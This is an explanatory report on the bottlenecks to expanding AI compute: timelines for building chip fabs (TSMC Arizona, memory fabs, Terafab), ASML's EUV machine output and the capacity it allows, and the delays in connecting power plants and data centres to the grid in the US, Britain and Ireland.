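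TSMC has moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2022 it planned to start the first fab in 2024 and the second in 2026. A later official schedule from NIST, the agency that manages the American chip subsidies, moved these dates to the first half of 2025 and to 2028. The first fab still opened in 2024. The second will not start in 2026, but it should start before 2028 because TSMC sped up its schedule to meet demand for 3-nanometre chips.

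By July 2026, workers were preparing the site for TSMC's fourth Arizona fab. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company broke ground on a fifth on December 4 without giving a production date. TSMC also started early work in 2026 on its first packaging plant in Arizona. Until that plant opens, AI dies made in Phoenix must be packaged elsewhere before they can go into a data centre.

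In Taiwan, TSMC expects to be quicker. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced on the October call that it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and start volume production in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. Some site work may have begun before the announcement, so the full lead time may be longer. Still, the company is building in a cluster where the suppliers, builders and engineers are already in place. According to 张's transcript, TSMC is also adding capacity without a new building by converting equipment in its existing fabs from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production.

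### New memory fabs

AI compute needs more memory wafers than logic wafers, so new memory fabs matter at least as much as TSMC's. The dates below come from the companies' announcements up to early 2026.

SK Hynix postponed a fab at Cheongju, South Korea, during the memory slump of 2023. It resumed construction in April 2024 and opened the cleanroom 18 months later, in October 2025. Micron broke ground in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022 and expected its first wafers there in mid-2027, nearly five years later, a period that included the same slump. Samsung decided in November 2025 to restart work on its fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, also in South Korea, and aims to open it in 2028.

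Micron also tried to save time by buying an existing fab. In January 2026 it agreed in outline to pay $1.8 billion for a Taiwanese company's fab with a large cleanroom, and it expected meaningful output from the second half of 2027. Even without having to build the shell and cleanroom, Micron needs about a year and a half to close the deal, install machines and start production. Chipmakers who responded to the memory shortage of late 2025 with new fabs will therefore add little before 2027 or 2028, so extra memory for AI has to come from existing fabs until then.

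### Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, is an ambitious test of how fast a fab can be built. The companies plan to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one campus in Grimes County, Texas. The first stage will cost $16.8 billion and should use Intel's new 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. According to two articles by Jin (2026), construction had begun by mid-August 2026 (*Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*), and the builders had poured concrete foundations by late September (*Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*).

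Musk aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but he called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Counting from August 2026, a fab would start production in June 2028 if it took VerWey's world average of 682 days, or in February 2029 if it took the American average of the 2010s. A fab as slow as TSMC's first in Arizona would reach volume production in the spring of 2030. To meet Musk's date, an organisation that has never run a chip factory would have to build one in Texas about as fast as experienced companies build them worldwide, and also get through the yield ramp. A small output in 2028 is possible, but volume production seems more likely in 2029 or 2030.

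Terafab plans to overlap some of the work. It wants a first test chip from its research centre in Austin in May or June 2027, well before the main fab is ready, according to InternetUA's *Маск планує запустити серійне виробництво чипів Terafab у 2028 році* (2026). Its engineers could then learn the process while the main fab is still being built. Intel, which joined the project in April 2026, can contribute experience. The supply of machines is a bigger worry. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. TSMC has also discussed working with Terafab, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab, and Musk has said that Terafab will run its own.

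Terafab's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power a year. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 700,000 of the million monthly wafers would be memory, which could rival Samsung's estimated DRAM capacity. At Patel's rate of 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for about 50 gigawatts a year, a twentieth of the goal. Chips that draw more power per wafer or need less memory would narrow the gap, but they would have to be very different from today's to close it.

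## How EUV lithography machines are made and how fast output can rise

Terafab and every other new fab for advanced chips will need EUV machines from ASML. The number ASML can ship each year limits how fast the world can add such fabs, although chipmakers can also increase the output of the machines they already own.

### What is inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Its four main parts are the light source, the optics, a stage that moves the mask (also called the reticle) and a stage that moves the wafer.

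The light source fires a laser at tiny droplets of tin. According to Patel, the laser hits each droplet three times. The first two pulses spread it into the right shape, and the third is so powerful that the tin gives off EUV light. A mirror collects the light and sends it into the optics. Every mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light that reaches it, so most of the light never gets to the wafer. A stronger source lets the machine expose more wafers an hour.

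Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. A defect in one layer or a slight error in the curve can ruin the image. Zeiss SMT, a Carl Zeiss subsidiary, is ASML's only supplier of optics, according to longform.social. Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines would need roughly 1,200 a year. That volume is too low for mass production, and Patel describes the work as close to a craft.

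The machine exposes one field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. While the light sweeps across the field, the mask moves one way and the wafer moves the other. The wafer then shifts to the next field, and the process repeats dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Each layer must still align with the layer below to within about 3 nanometres. Most of the moving parts must be accurate to less than one nanometre, because their errors add up.

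ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, in a section of its clean rooms called a cabin. The machine is too big to ship whole, so workers take it apart, fly the pieces to the customer, then reassemble and retest it. Patel says this takes many months.

The optics are probably the slowest part to make, because Zeiss has to shape, coat and measure each mirror to a fraction of a nanometre, and few people can do this work. A shortage of optics has already held back ASML's older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. In 2025 ASML expected weak demand for these machines and had Zeiss prepare for far fewer of them. Demand then recovered, but ASML shipped few immersion machines in the first half of 2026 and expected to catch up only in the second, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's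 July investor call. The company expects to ship about 130 in 2026, no more than in 2025.

Much of the growth in EUV output now under way rests on decisions made several years ago. At the peak of the Covid chip boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). It responded by preparing an expansion that it could activate when needed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the July call that the company and its suppliers had already made big investments in the parts with long lead times.

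Patel's figure of more than ten thousand suppliers is about twice the 5,100 in ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. Patel may also be counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

### How ASML is raising output

ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines this year. It plans to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. The standard machines are called low-NA, after the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. ASML also makes a few High-NA machines, which handle a wider cone and print finer patterns.

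Counts of EUV machines for 2025 vary between 44 and 48, probably because only some include High-NA machines. ASML booked the sale of one High-NA machine in the second quarter, one in the third and two in the fourth, which would explain the difference. Growth from 44 to 65 low-NA machines also fits the company's forecast that its EUV sales will rise by more than 45% in 2026.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Growth | Status in October 2026 |
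|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | 48% | Expected |
| 2027 | About 85 | 30% | Planned |
| 2028 | 110, perhaps about 120 | 30–40% | Under study |

These plans have grown quickly. In April, ASML (2026) was promising at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027.

ASML's main internal change is to shorten its cycle time, which was about 22 weeks a few quarters before July 2026. The company is working to cut it to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Dassen sees room to shorten the test programme without losing quality, and says customers are open to this. However, a fault that ASML misses in the Netherlands may be harder to fix at the customer's fab. ASML is also moving prototypes and research machines out of its cabins to make room for machines it can sell.

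By Little's law, making 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each takes about 27 cabins, if each machine occupies one. At 15.5 weeks, the same cabins could produce about 92 machines a year, enough for the 85 planned for 2027 as long as parts arrive on time. Making 110 a year at that pace would take about 33 cabins, so ASML would have to free five or six more.

The shorter cycle takes only six or seven weeks off customers' wait of more than a year for a machine.

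Each machine is also getting faster. ASML has raised the rated speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model should reach 260 and add to capacity around 2028. With a 1,000-watt light source, which the company has demonstrated, it expects 330 wafers an hour in 2031. ASML will also ship almost none of an older, slower model in 2027. As a result, the machines shipped that year will provide about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, with only 30% more machines, according to Dassen.

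Upgrades to machines already in fabs are the quickest way to add capacity. ASML (2026) says many upgrades are largely software, so the customer doesn't have to stop the machine for long. Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If upgrades made 275 machines 10% faster, they would add as much capacity as about 27 new machines, without requiring any new mirrors. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third.

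ASML can make its planned output increases for 2027 and 2028 in its existing clean rooms. To grow further, the company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The first phase should open in 2029. A factory for lithography machines therefore takes about as long to build as a chip factory, and its machines must then be installed in fabs before they produce any chips.

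### A promise in April and a shortfall in October

In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July Dassen said 85 machines seemed to balance what customers wanted in 2027 with what ASML and its suppliers could do. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that the planned expansion also took Terafab's needs into account.

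By October, Fouquet was saying that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. The shortfall arose because customers had raised their forecasts, not because ASML had cut its plans. Some customers wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen machines on top of the 110 for 2028, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

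Some of the new demand may be inflated, because customers often order more than they need in a shortage, but ASML now requires large down payments, which should discourage this.

TSMC, ASML's biggest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion. That doesn't necessarily contradict Fouquet, who was talking about total demand, because TSMC meant only its own plans. Those plans are smaller than AI companies would like, and ASML has good reason to favor its biggest customer. But TSMC's finance chief said in October that equipment was in short supply, so the company seems to have become less confident.

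Fouquet says ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, are not currently the limiting factor. If so, the limit is in ASML's own assembly, testing and clean-room space, where a shorter cycle time helps. Patel, who saw the suppliers as more of a constraint, expected in March 2026 that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was studying an output of 110 machines for 2028, so Patel's forecast already looks too low, though ASML hasn't built those machines yet.

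### How many gigawatts the machines allow

Patel estimates that a gigawatt a year requires about three and a half EUV machines, based on 2 million exposures and 75 wafers an hour. If each 3-nanometre logic wafer takes 20 exposures, that total implies about five for each memory wafer. At these rates, Terafab's long-term goal of a million wafers a month, most of them memory, would require about 190 EUV machines. That is more than ASML expects to ship to all its customers in 2026 and 2027 combined.

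Patel estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by the end of 2030. That counts the 250 to 300 already installed, plus 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and annual additions that rise gradually to 100 in 2030. If all of them were used for AI chips, the industry could supply about 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that.

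ASML's later plans raise the total somewhat. If there were 275 machines at the start, and ASML ships 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, the total reaches 755. But the machines that ship in 2030 will make few chips that year, because customers still have to install and test them. Excluding them leaves 645 machines, enough for about 190 gigawatts, so the installation delay nearly cancels out the higher output.

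The other inputs matter more. The table starts from 645 machines and changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt a year | Most AI capacity the machines could supply in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs, all machines used for AI | 3.4 | 190 GW |
| 110 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 2.3 | 280 GW |
| 2.5 million exposures per gigawatt instead of 2 million | 4.2 | 150 GW |
| Half of the machines' time used for AI | 3.4 | 95 GW |
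| All three changes together | 2.9 | 110 GW |

Throughput is the least certain of these inputs. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 that ASML gives for its current model. Fabs do get fewer wafers an hour than ASML's rating, partly because ASML rates its machines at a fairly low dose of light. Fabs often use a higher dose to print fine patterns reliably, which makes each wafer take longer. Many installed machines are also older and slower. But Patel left out future gains in speed for simplicity, so 75 is probably too low for 2030.

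The number of exposures per gigawatt could well rise. Fouquet says new generations of logic and memory chips use more EUV layers. If a memory wafer needed eight exposures instead of five, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million exposures.

AI compute has had room to grow so far because AI chips use only part of the available EUV machine time. Patel estimates that the United States alone is adding about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. By Patel's figures, the chips for that capacity would occupy about 68 EUV machines, or a quarter of those installed. The next table assumes that this 20 gigawatts grows 1.8-fold a year, the rate at which the power needed for new AI chips has been growing, according to the estimate from Epoch AI's data. It counts each EUV machine from the year after ASML ships it.

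| Year | EUV machines at work | New AI capacity | Share of machine time needed at constant speed | Share needed if average speed rises 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 20 GW | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 340 | 36 GW | 36% | 33% |
| 2028 | 425 | 65 GW | 52% | 43% |
| 2029 | 535 | 117 GW | 74% | 55% |
| 2030 | 645 | 210 GW | 110% | 75% |

If the machines get no faster, new ones could cover nearly all the growth in AI until 2028, and phones and computers would keep about as much machine time as they have now. In 2029 AI would have to take about a third of that time from them. By 2030 AI would need more than the whole fleet. This is consistent with Patel's view that ASML becomes the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029.

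If the machines' average speed rises 10% a year, chipmakers don't have to take any capacity from other products before 2031, which postpones the shortage by about two years. That pace is optimistic, but ASML's plans for faster models and upgrades make it possible.

Better chips would help in the same way. The 1.8-fold growth in the table assumes that compute per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year. If it grew 1.6-fold a year, AI would need only about 62% of machine time in 2030, even with no gain in machine speed. The table also leaves out AI capacity outside the United States, which would make the shortage come sooner.

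These calculations suggest that AI compute can't keep growing at its recent pace into the early 2030s unless ASML makes many more EUV machines than it now plans, the machines become much faster, or chipmakers find a way to use fewer of them. The calculations can't show that EUV machines will be the binding constraint in a given year, because memory fabs, TSMC's cleanrooms or electricity may run short first.

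### Older processes

Chipmakers printed 7-nanometre chips without EUV before it was ready for mass production, and they could make AI chips that way again. Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which was made this way, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Patel puts a Rubin package at about 5,000 trillion. Some of that difference comes from better design, which Nvidia could also use on the older process.

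The harder problem is moving data between chips. Large models run on many chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used 160 to serve one model. According to Patel, data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7-nanometre chip has less computing power than a more advanced one, so the same model needs more chips, and more of its data has to move over the slower links between them. Huawei puts several dies into one package in its Ascend chips, which helps, but makers of more advanced chips can do the same.

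The podcast's host assumed that the world's 7-nanometre fabs make about 150,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for about 33 gigawatts a year if a 7-nanometre wafer supplied chips with the same total power draw as a 3-nanometre one, so the host's suggestion that these fabs might add 50 to 100 gigawatts looks too high. The older chips would do much less computing per gigawatt, and the fabs would have to stop making everything else. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. Patel thinks companies might turn to older processes if they become desperate enough for compute, but considers it unlikely.

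### Multiple patterning with older machines

A DUV machine can't print the finest lines side by side in one exposure, but it can print every second line and fill the gaps with another exposure, a method called multiple patterning. China's fabs use this method to make 7-nanometre chips with ASML's DUV machines.

Multiple patterning adds masks, etching steps and the risk of misaligned patterns, so wafers take longer to make and more chips fail. Memory makers have been replacing it with single EUV exposures because this costs less.

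Chipmakers could go back to DUV for the least demanding layers. If 3-nanometre logic used EUV for 15 layers instead of 20, a gigawatt would need 275,000 fewer EUV exposures, or about 14%. Engineers would first have to develop and qualify the changed process, so this is more practical for a new generation of chips than for one already in production. DUV immersion machines are also in limited supply. ASML plans to increase their output by 30% in 2027, the same rate as for EUV, and its October warning of a shortfall was not limited to EUV.

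### High-NA machines

The finest layers of future chips may need two or three exposures on a low-NA EUV machine, but a High-NA machine can print some of them in one. According to ASML, chipmakers have reported cutting the number of masks for such layers from three to one and the number of process steps from about 100 to 10.

The newest High-NA model processes up to 175 wafers an hour, according to The Component Club's *ASML Q2 2025* (2025). A low-NA machine running at 230 wafers an hour finishes only about 77 if each wafer needs three exposures. One High-NA machine could do the work of more than two low-NA machines on those layers, but it would be slower on layers that a low-NA machine can print in one exposure. It also exposes only half the usual field at a time. The largest AI dies nearly fill that field, so designers would have to divide them or join two exposures precisely.

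In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made partly with High-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses them for certain layers of its Panther Lake processors, which it can also print on low-NA machines with the same yield. This is good evidence that the machines work in production, but they still add little capacity because ASML expects to sell only four or five in 2026. An analyst on the July call noted that TSMC considers them too expensive. Fouquet replied that they will save money once they are as reliable as low-NA machines.

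High-NA machines also come from ASML, with optics from Zeiss, so a large increase in their output would probably compete with low-NA production for some of the same people, parts and clean-room space.

### Chinese EUV machines

Export restrictions bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own. Patel expects them to have working machines by 2030, but not to be making them in large numbers by then.

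ASML's history supports this caution. It had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s, but the machines were not accurate or reliable enough for a fab, and mass production with them began only around 2020. China may need less time because it has many engineers and plenty of money, and it knows that the approach works. Patel is more confident about DUV, the older technology, and guesses that China could make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, compared with the several hundred ASML currently makes.

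Any Chinese EUV machines would go first to Chinese fabs, which can't buy ASML's. These machines could give China more advanced computing in the 2030s, but they would do little to relieve a shortage at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix before then.

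## Connecting a data centre or power plant to the grid

Interconnection is the process of connecting a power plant or a large user, such as a data centre, to the public grid. In the United States, a typical new power plant takes about five years to go from application to operation. Even the largest data centres take less than two years to build, so the wait for power often determines when a site can open.

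Seven regional operators run the grid across much of the US, and utilities run it elsewhere. PJM, the largest, covers a region from New Jersey to Illinois, including northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centres. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, which leaves ERCOT largely outside its authority.

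### How a power plant joins the grid

A developer files a request that gives the plant's size, type and location, along with a deposit and proof of rights to the land. The request then waits in a queue until engineers can study it. They run three main calculations:

- A power-flow study works out how much each line and transformer would carry with the new plant running, for example at the summer peak. Engineers repeat it with one line or plant switched off at a time, because the grid must survive the loss of any of them.
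- A short-circuit study checks whether the existing circuit breakers could interrupt the larger current that would flow into a fault.
- A stability study simulates the seconds after a fault, to see whether the voltage recovers and the generators stay in step.

If a line would overload or a breaker is too weak, the grid needs an upgrade. Engineers design the upgrades and estimate their cost in a facilities study, and the operator divides the cost among the projects that need them. The developer then either withdraws or signs an interconnection agreement, which fixes the costs and operating terms. The plant and the upgrades are usually built after the agreement is signed.

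One withdrawal can invalidate the studies of other projects. Suppose a line has room for 500 megawatts, and three plants of 300 megawatts each apply one after another. The first fits. The second would overload the line, so its developer must pay for a $60 million upgrade that adds 600 megawatts, which also leaves enough room for the third. If the first plant withdraws, the second can connect without the upgrade, but the third cannot. The third plant's developer, who expected to pay nothing for upgrades, must now pay for this one and may withdraw too.

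Studying the three plants as a group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Together they need the upgrade and pay $20 million each. If one withdraws, the other two still need it and pay $30 million each. If another then withdraws because of the higher cost, the last plant needs no upgrade. On a real grid, power flows along every available path, so one withdrawal can change the study results for many projects, including some in a neighbouring region.

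### How long the queue is, and where the time goes

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard figures on US grid connection queues. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition, 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect at the end of 2025. That is well above the capacity of all existing American power plants, but below the peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts two years earlier.

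Most of these projects will never operate. Of the capacity in applications from 2000 to 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. At the same rate, today's queue would yield about 270 gigawatts. Solar and storage make up nearly three quarters of the queue, and their capacity figures overstate how much round-the-clock demand they could serve. Gas capacity in the queue is growing fastest, and rose 86% in 2025 to 253 gigawatts.

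The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and the median time from request to operation was more than five years. Interconnection.fyi, which helps the lab compile its data, reports in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) that the median time from request to operation was 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 in 2025.

Studies account for only part of that time. The previous edition of the lab's *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that projects of 20 megawatts or more typically took about 30 months to get from request to agreement. Plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months from agreement to operation, compared with 11 months for those that opened in 2007. The 30-month and 35-month figures cover different projects, so they can't be added. But the second suggests that even if studies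 were instant, projects would still wait nearly three years.

After signing a grid connection agreement, developers spend much of the remaining time getting permits, finding a buyer for the power, and waiting for transmission lines. In California, the typical solar plant built since 2018 took more than four years after signing to start operating. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 36% of the connection requests with agreements signed between 2000 and 2021.

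Texas connects power plants faster because its "connect and manage" approach doesn't make a new plant wait for upgrades to the wider network. If the lines are full, the grid operator, ERCOT, tells the plant to produce less, so some plants can't sell all the power they could make. Connection requests in Texas took an average of 23 months to reach an agreement, while comparable requests elsewhere took 35. Texas also had the highest completion rate of any region, at 22% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019.

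### How a data centre joins the grid

A large user applies through the local utility. Engineers then check whether the lines can bring enough power to the site in the hardest conditions. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) lists three such conditions for 2028 to 2032: the summer peak, a period with no solar power, and an autumn peak.

Grid operators need to know how a site will behave in a disturbance, because data centres switch to backup power when the voltage dips. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load to disconnect from the grid almost at once, leaving a sudden surplus of power.

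Grid operators are receiving applications much faster than they can study them. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that large users in the Texas queue had requested 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025. By mid-2026 the total was 438 gigawatts, nearly 90% of it for data centres, according to ERCOT (2026). The highest demand ERCOT has served is 85.5 gigawatts.

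Many of these data centres will never be built. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, and some applicants were speculators. Developers can also apply in several places for one project, much as chip buyers inflate their orders in a shortage. According to lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's figures, 9.0 gigawatts had permission to switch on in March 2026 and 3.9 gigawatts were operating.

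ERCOT used to study large electricity users one at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. It now studies them in batches. Developers had to submit technical studies for the first batch, Batch Zero, by July 10, 2026. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, reports that projects totalling about 205 gigawatts qualified. Another 274 gigawatts lacked a suitable study, and 20 gigawatts lacked a model of how the site would behave in a disturbance.

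ERCOT plans to tell each Batch Zero developer in spring 2027 how many megawatts the grid can supply in each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers must then post financial security and prove they control their sites. ERCOT will publish the final transmission plan in the autumn. Projects that missed Batch Zero can apply for the next batch from summer 2027.

The Batch Zero schedule has already slipped once. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered checks on data centres before they could proceed (ERCOT, *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). The classifications due on August 7 came out on September 3, and only conditionally, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

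A region with enough power lines may still have too few power plants. PJM holds auctions that pay plants in advance to be available. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that after three years of maximum prices, the latest auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new capacity. The auction was for capacity in 2028, and few new plants could get through the connection queue, obtain their equipment and open by then.

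### Lines, transformers and switchgear

A large site needs a substation, which has transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear, including circuit breakers, to cut off a faulty section. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants. Large power transformers took about 50 weeks in 2021. Waits for high-voltage circuit breakers have also been long.

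Transformers have long lead times partly because utilities are replacing old equipment while new power plants, factories and data centres need their own. The cores require a special electrical steel that few mills make, and skilled workers wind many of the coils by hand. Makers usually design each large transformer for one customer, so they can't keep many in stock. They have also been wary of building factories for a boom that might end.

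Most of the wait for a large transformer is probably time in the manufacturer's queue. In the early 2010s, the US Department of Energy found that buyers typically waited 5 to 16 months, and the product has not changed much since. More factories and trained workers could therefore shorten the wait again, though they take years to add. If a developer orders a transformer while the grid studies are still under way, the wait may not delay the project.

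New transmission lines take longer. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that planning, permitting and building new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years. Construction can be a small part of that time. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the federal land agency in 2008, began building in 2023 and planned to finish in 2026.

Permits for a transmission line take a long time because the line crosses many owners' land, and each owner can object. In the US, a line between states generally needs approval from each state it crosses, even one that gets little of the power. A line on federal land also needs an environmental review, which opponents can challenge in court. Utilities can avoid much of the permitting by replacing the wires on existing towers with better ones, which can roughly double a line's capacity.

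### What the American reforms have changed

FERC's Order 2023, which took effect in most regions in 2024, requires grid operators to study power plants in groups and to favour projects that are ready over those that applied first. Developers pay larger deposits and must control 90% of their site when they apply. Grid operators face penalties if they finish studies late.

The queues have shrunk since then. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, calculates that the seven regional operators removed 460 gigawatts between 2023 and 2026. Weak projects are also leaving sooner. Those that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025. Interconnection.fyi sees this as a sign that the order is working. The drop is more convincing because it occurred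 even though the 2026 figure includes 353 old requests from 2022 and 2023 that PJM cleared out.

But the order was not the only cause. A July 2025 law brought forward the end of tax credits for renewable energy, and S&P Global (2026) gives this as one reason why the share of renewables and batteries in the queues is falling. Some developers probably left because their projects no longer made financial sense.

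The shorter wait for plants that opened in 2026 is even weaker evidence of the order's effect, because a plant that waited 4.8 years applied in 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. California, Texas and two central regions signed record volumes of agreements in 2025, but Texas doesn't have to follow the order. Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the order's full effect.

Reform for large users is further behind. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC asked for comments on whether such users should pay the full cost of their grid upgrades, and whether those willing to cut their consumption could get their studies done within 60 days.

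States objected that the proposal intruded on their powers. FERC decided against a national rule, which it thought would take longer and invite more lawsuits, according to National Law Review. On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered the six regional operators under its authority to justify or change their own rules. Five of them filed plans in November (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

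The rulemaking has produced proposals but no measured reduction in waiting times more than a year after it began. A one-year study would be a large improvement on the three years that power plants now wait for an agreement, but it would not speed up transformer deliveries or settle who pays for the lines. Utilities already ask large users for substantial guarantees. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says these often cover the expected cost of serving the site for ten years. One FERC commissioner still doubts that privately negotiated agreements will protect other customers from paying part of the bill.

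### Britain and Ireland

Britain had a similar problem with speculative projects, but its reform went further. By early 2025 more than 700 gigawatts of projects were waiting to connect, some with connection dates in the late 2030s. The system operator, NESO, used to work through projects in order of arrival, but now gives priority to those that are ready to build and fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs.

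In December 2025 NESO announced the reordered queue, which gave priority to about 283 gigawatts of generation and storage. Of this, 132 gigawatts should connect by 2030 and the rest by 2035. More than half of the old queue lost its place. Many of the chosen projects still need new lines, so it will take several years to see whether they connect on time.

| System | Who is waiting | Size of queue | For comparison |
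|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Power plants and storage | 2,061 GW (end of 2025) | About 1,320 GW installed at the end of 2024 |
| Texas | Large users | 438 GW (mid-2026) | Record demand of 85.5 GW |
| Britain | Power plants and storage | Over 700 GW before the reform, 283 GW with priority after it | Peak demand under 50 GW |
| Britain | Large users | 125 GW (June 2025) | Peak demand under 50 GW |

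The queue of large electricity users waiting to connect to Britain's grid tripled in the seven months to June 2025, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem. A government can rank power plants by how much solar, wind or storage the country needs, but ranking data centres is harder.

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had for several years largely refused to connect new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator issued rules requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. This eases the strain on the grid but makes the developer responsible for building a power plant as well.

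### Connection in exchange for flexible use

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of it has spare capacity the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to use less power during those hours could connect without waiting for new power plants and lines.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues at Duke University, 2025) estimates how much demand could fit in this way. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. The study adds a constant new load to each region and calculates how often that load would have to cut back to keep total demand below the region's past peak.

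| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | About 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | About 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | About 366 |

In most of the hours when its supply is cut, the new load would still get at least half its power. If the US adds 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026 and annual additions grow 1.8-fold each year, 76 gigawatts would be enough for the additions until some time in 2028.

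The estimate is best read as an upper limit because it leaves out transmission. A region's spare power plants may be in the north and the data centre in the south, with the line between them already full. The study also assumes that the plants that met past peaks will be available whenever needed. Operators use the mild months to repair plants, and a large constant load would leave less time for this. New factories and electric cars will also draw on the same spare capacity.

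Losing 0.25% of a data centre's output costs little compared with the value of opening a year earlier, although owners object that idle chips are expensive. A $50 billion site written off over five years costs about $10 billion a year, so the loss would be about $25 million. Owners also can't know in advance how many hours the grid operator will ask them to cut their power use, and a hot summer could bring several times the average, which is a more serious concern. Some customers can't accept interruptions, so the site would need batteries or generators.

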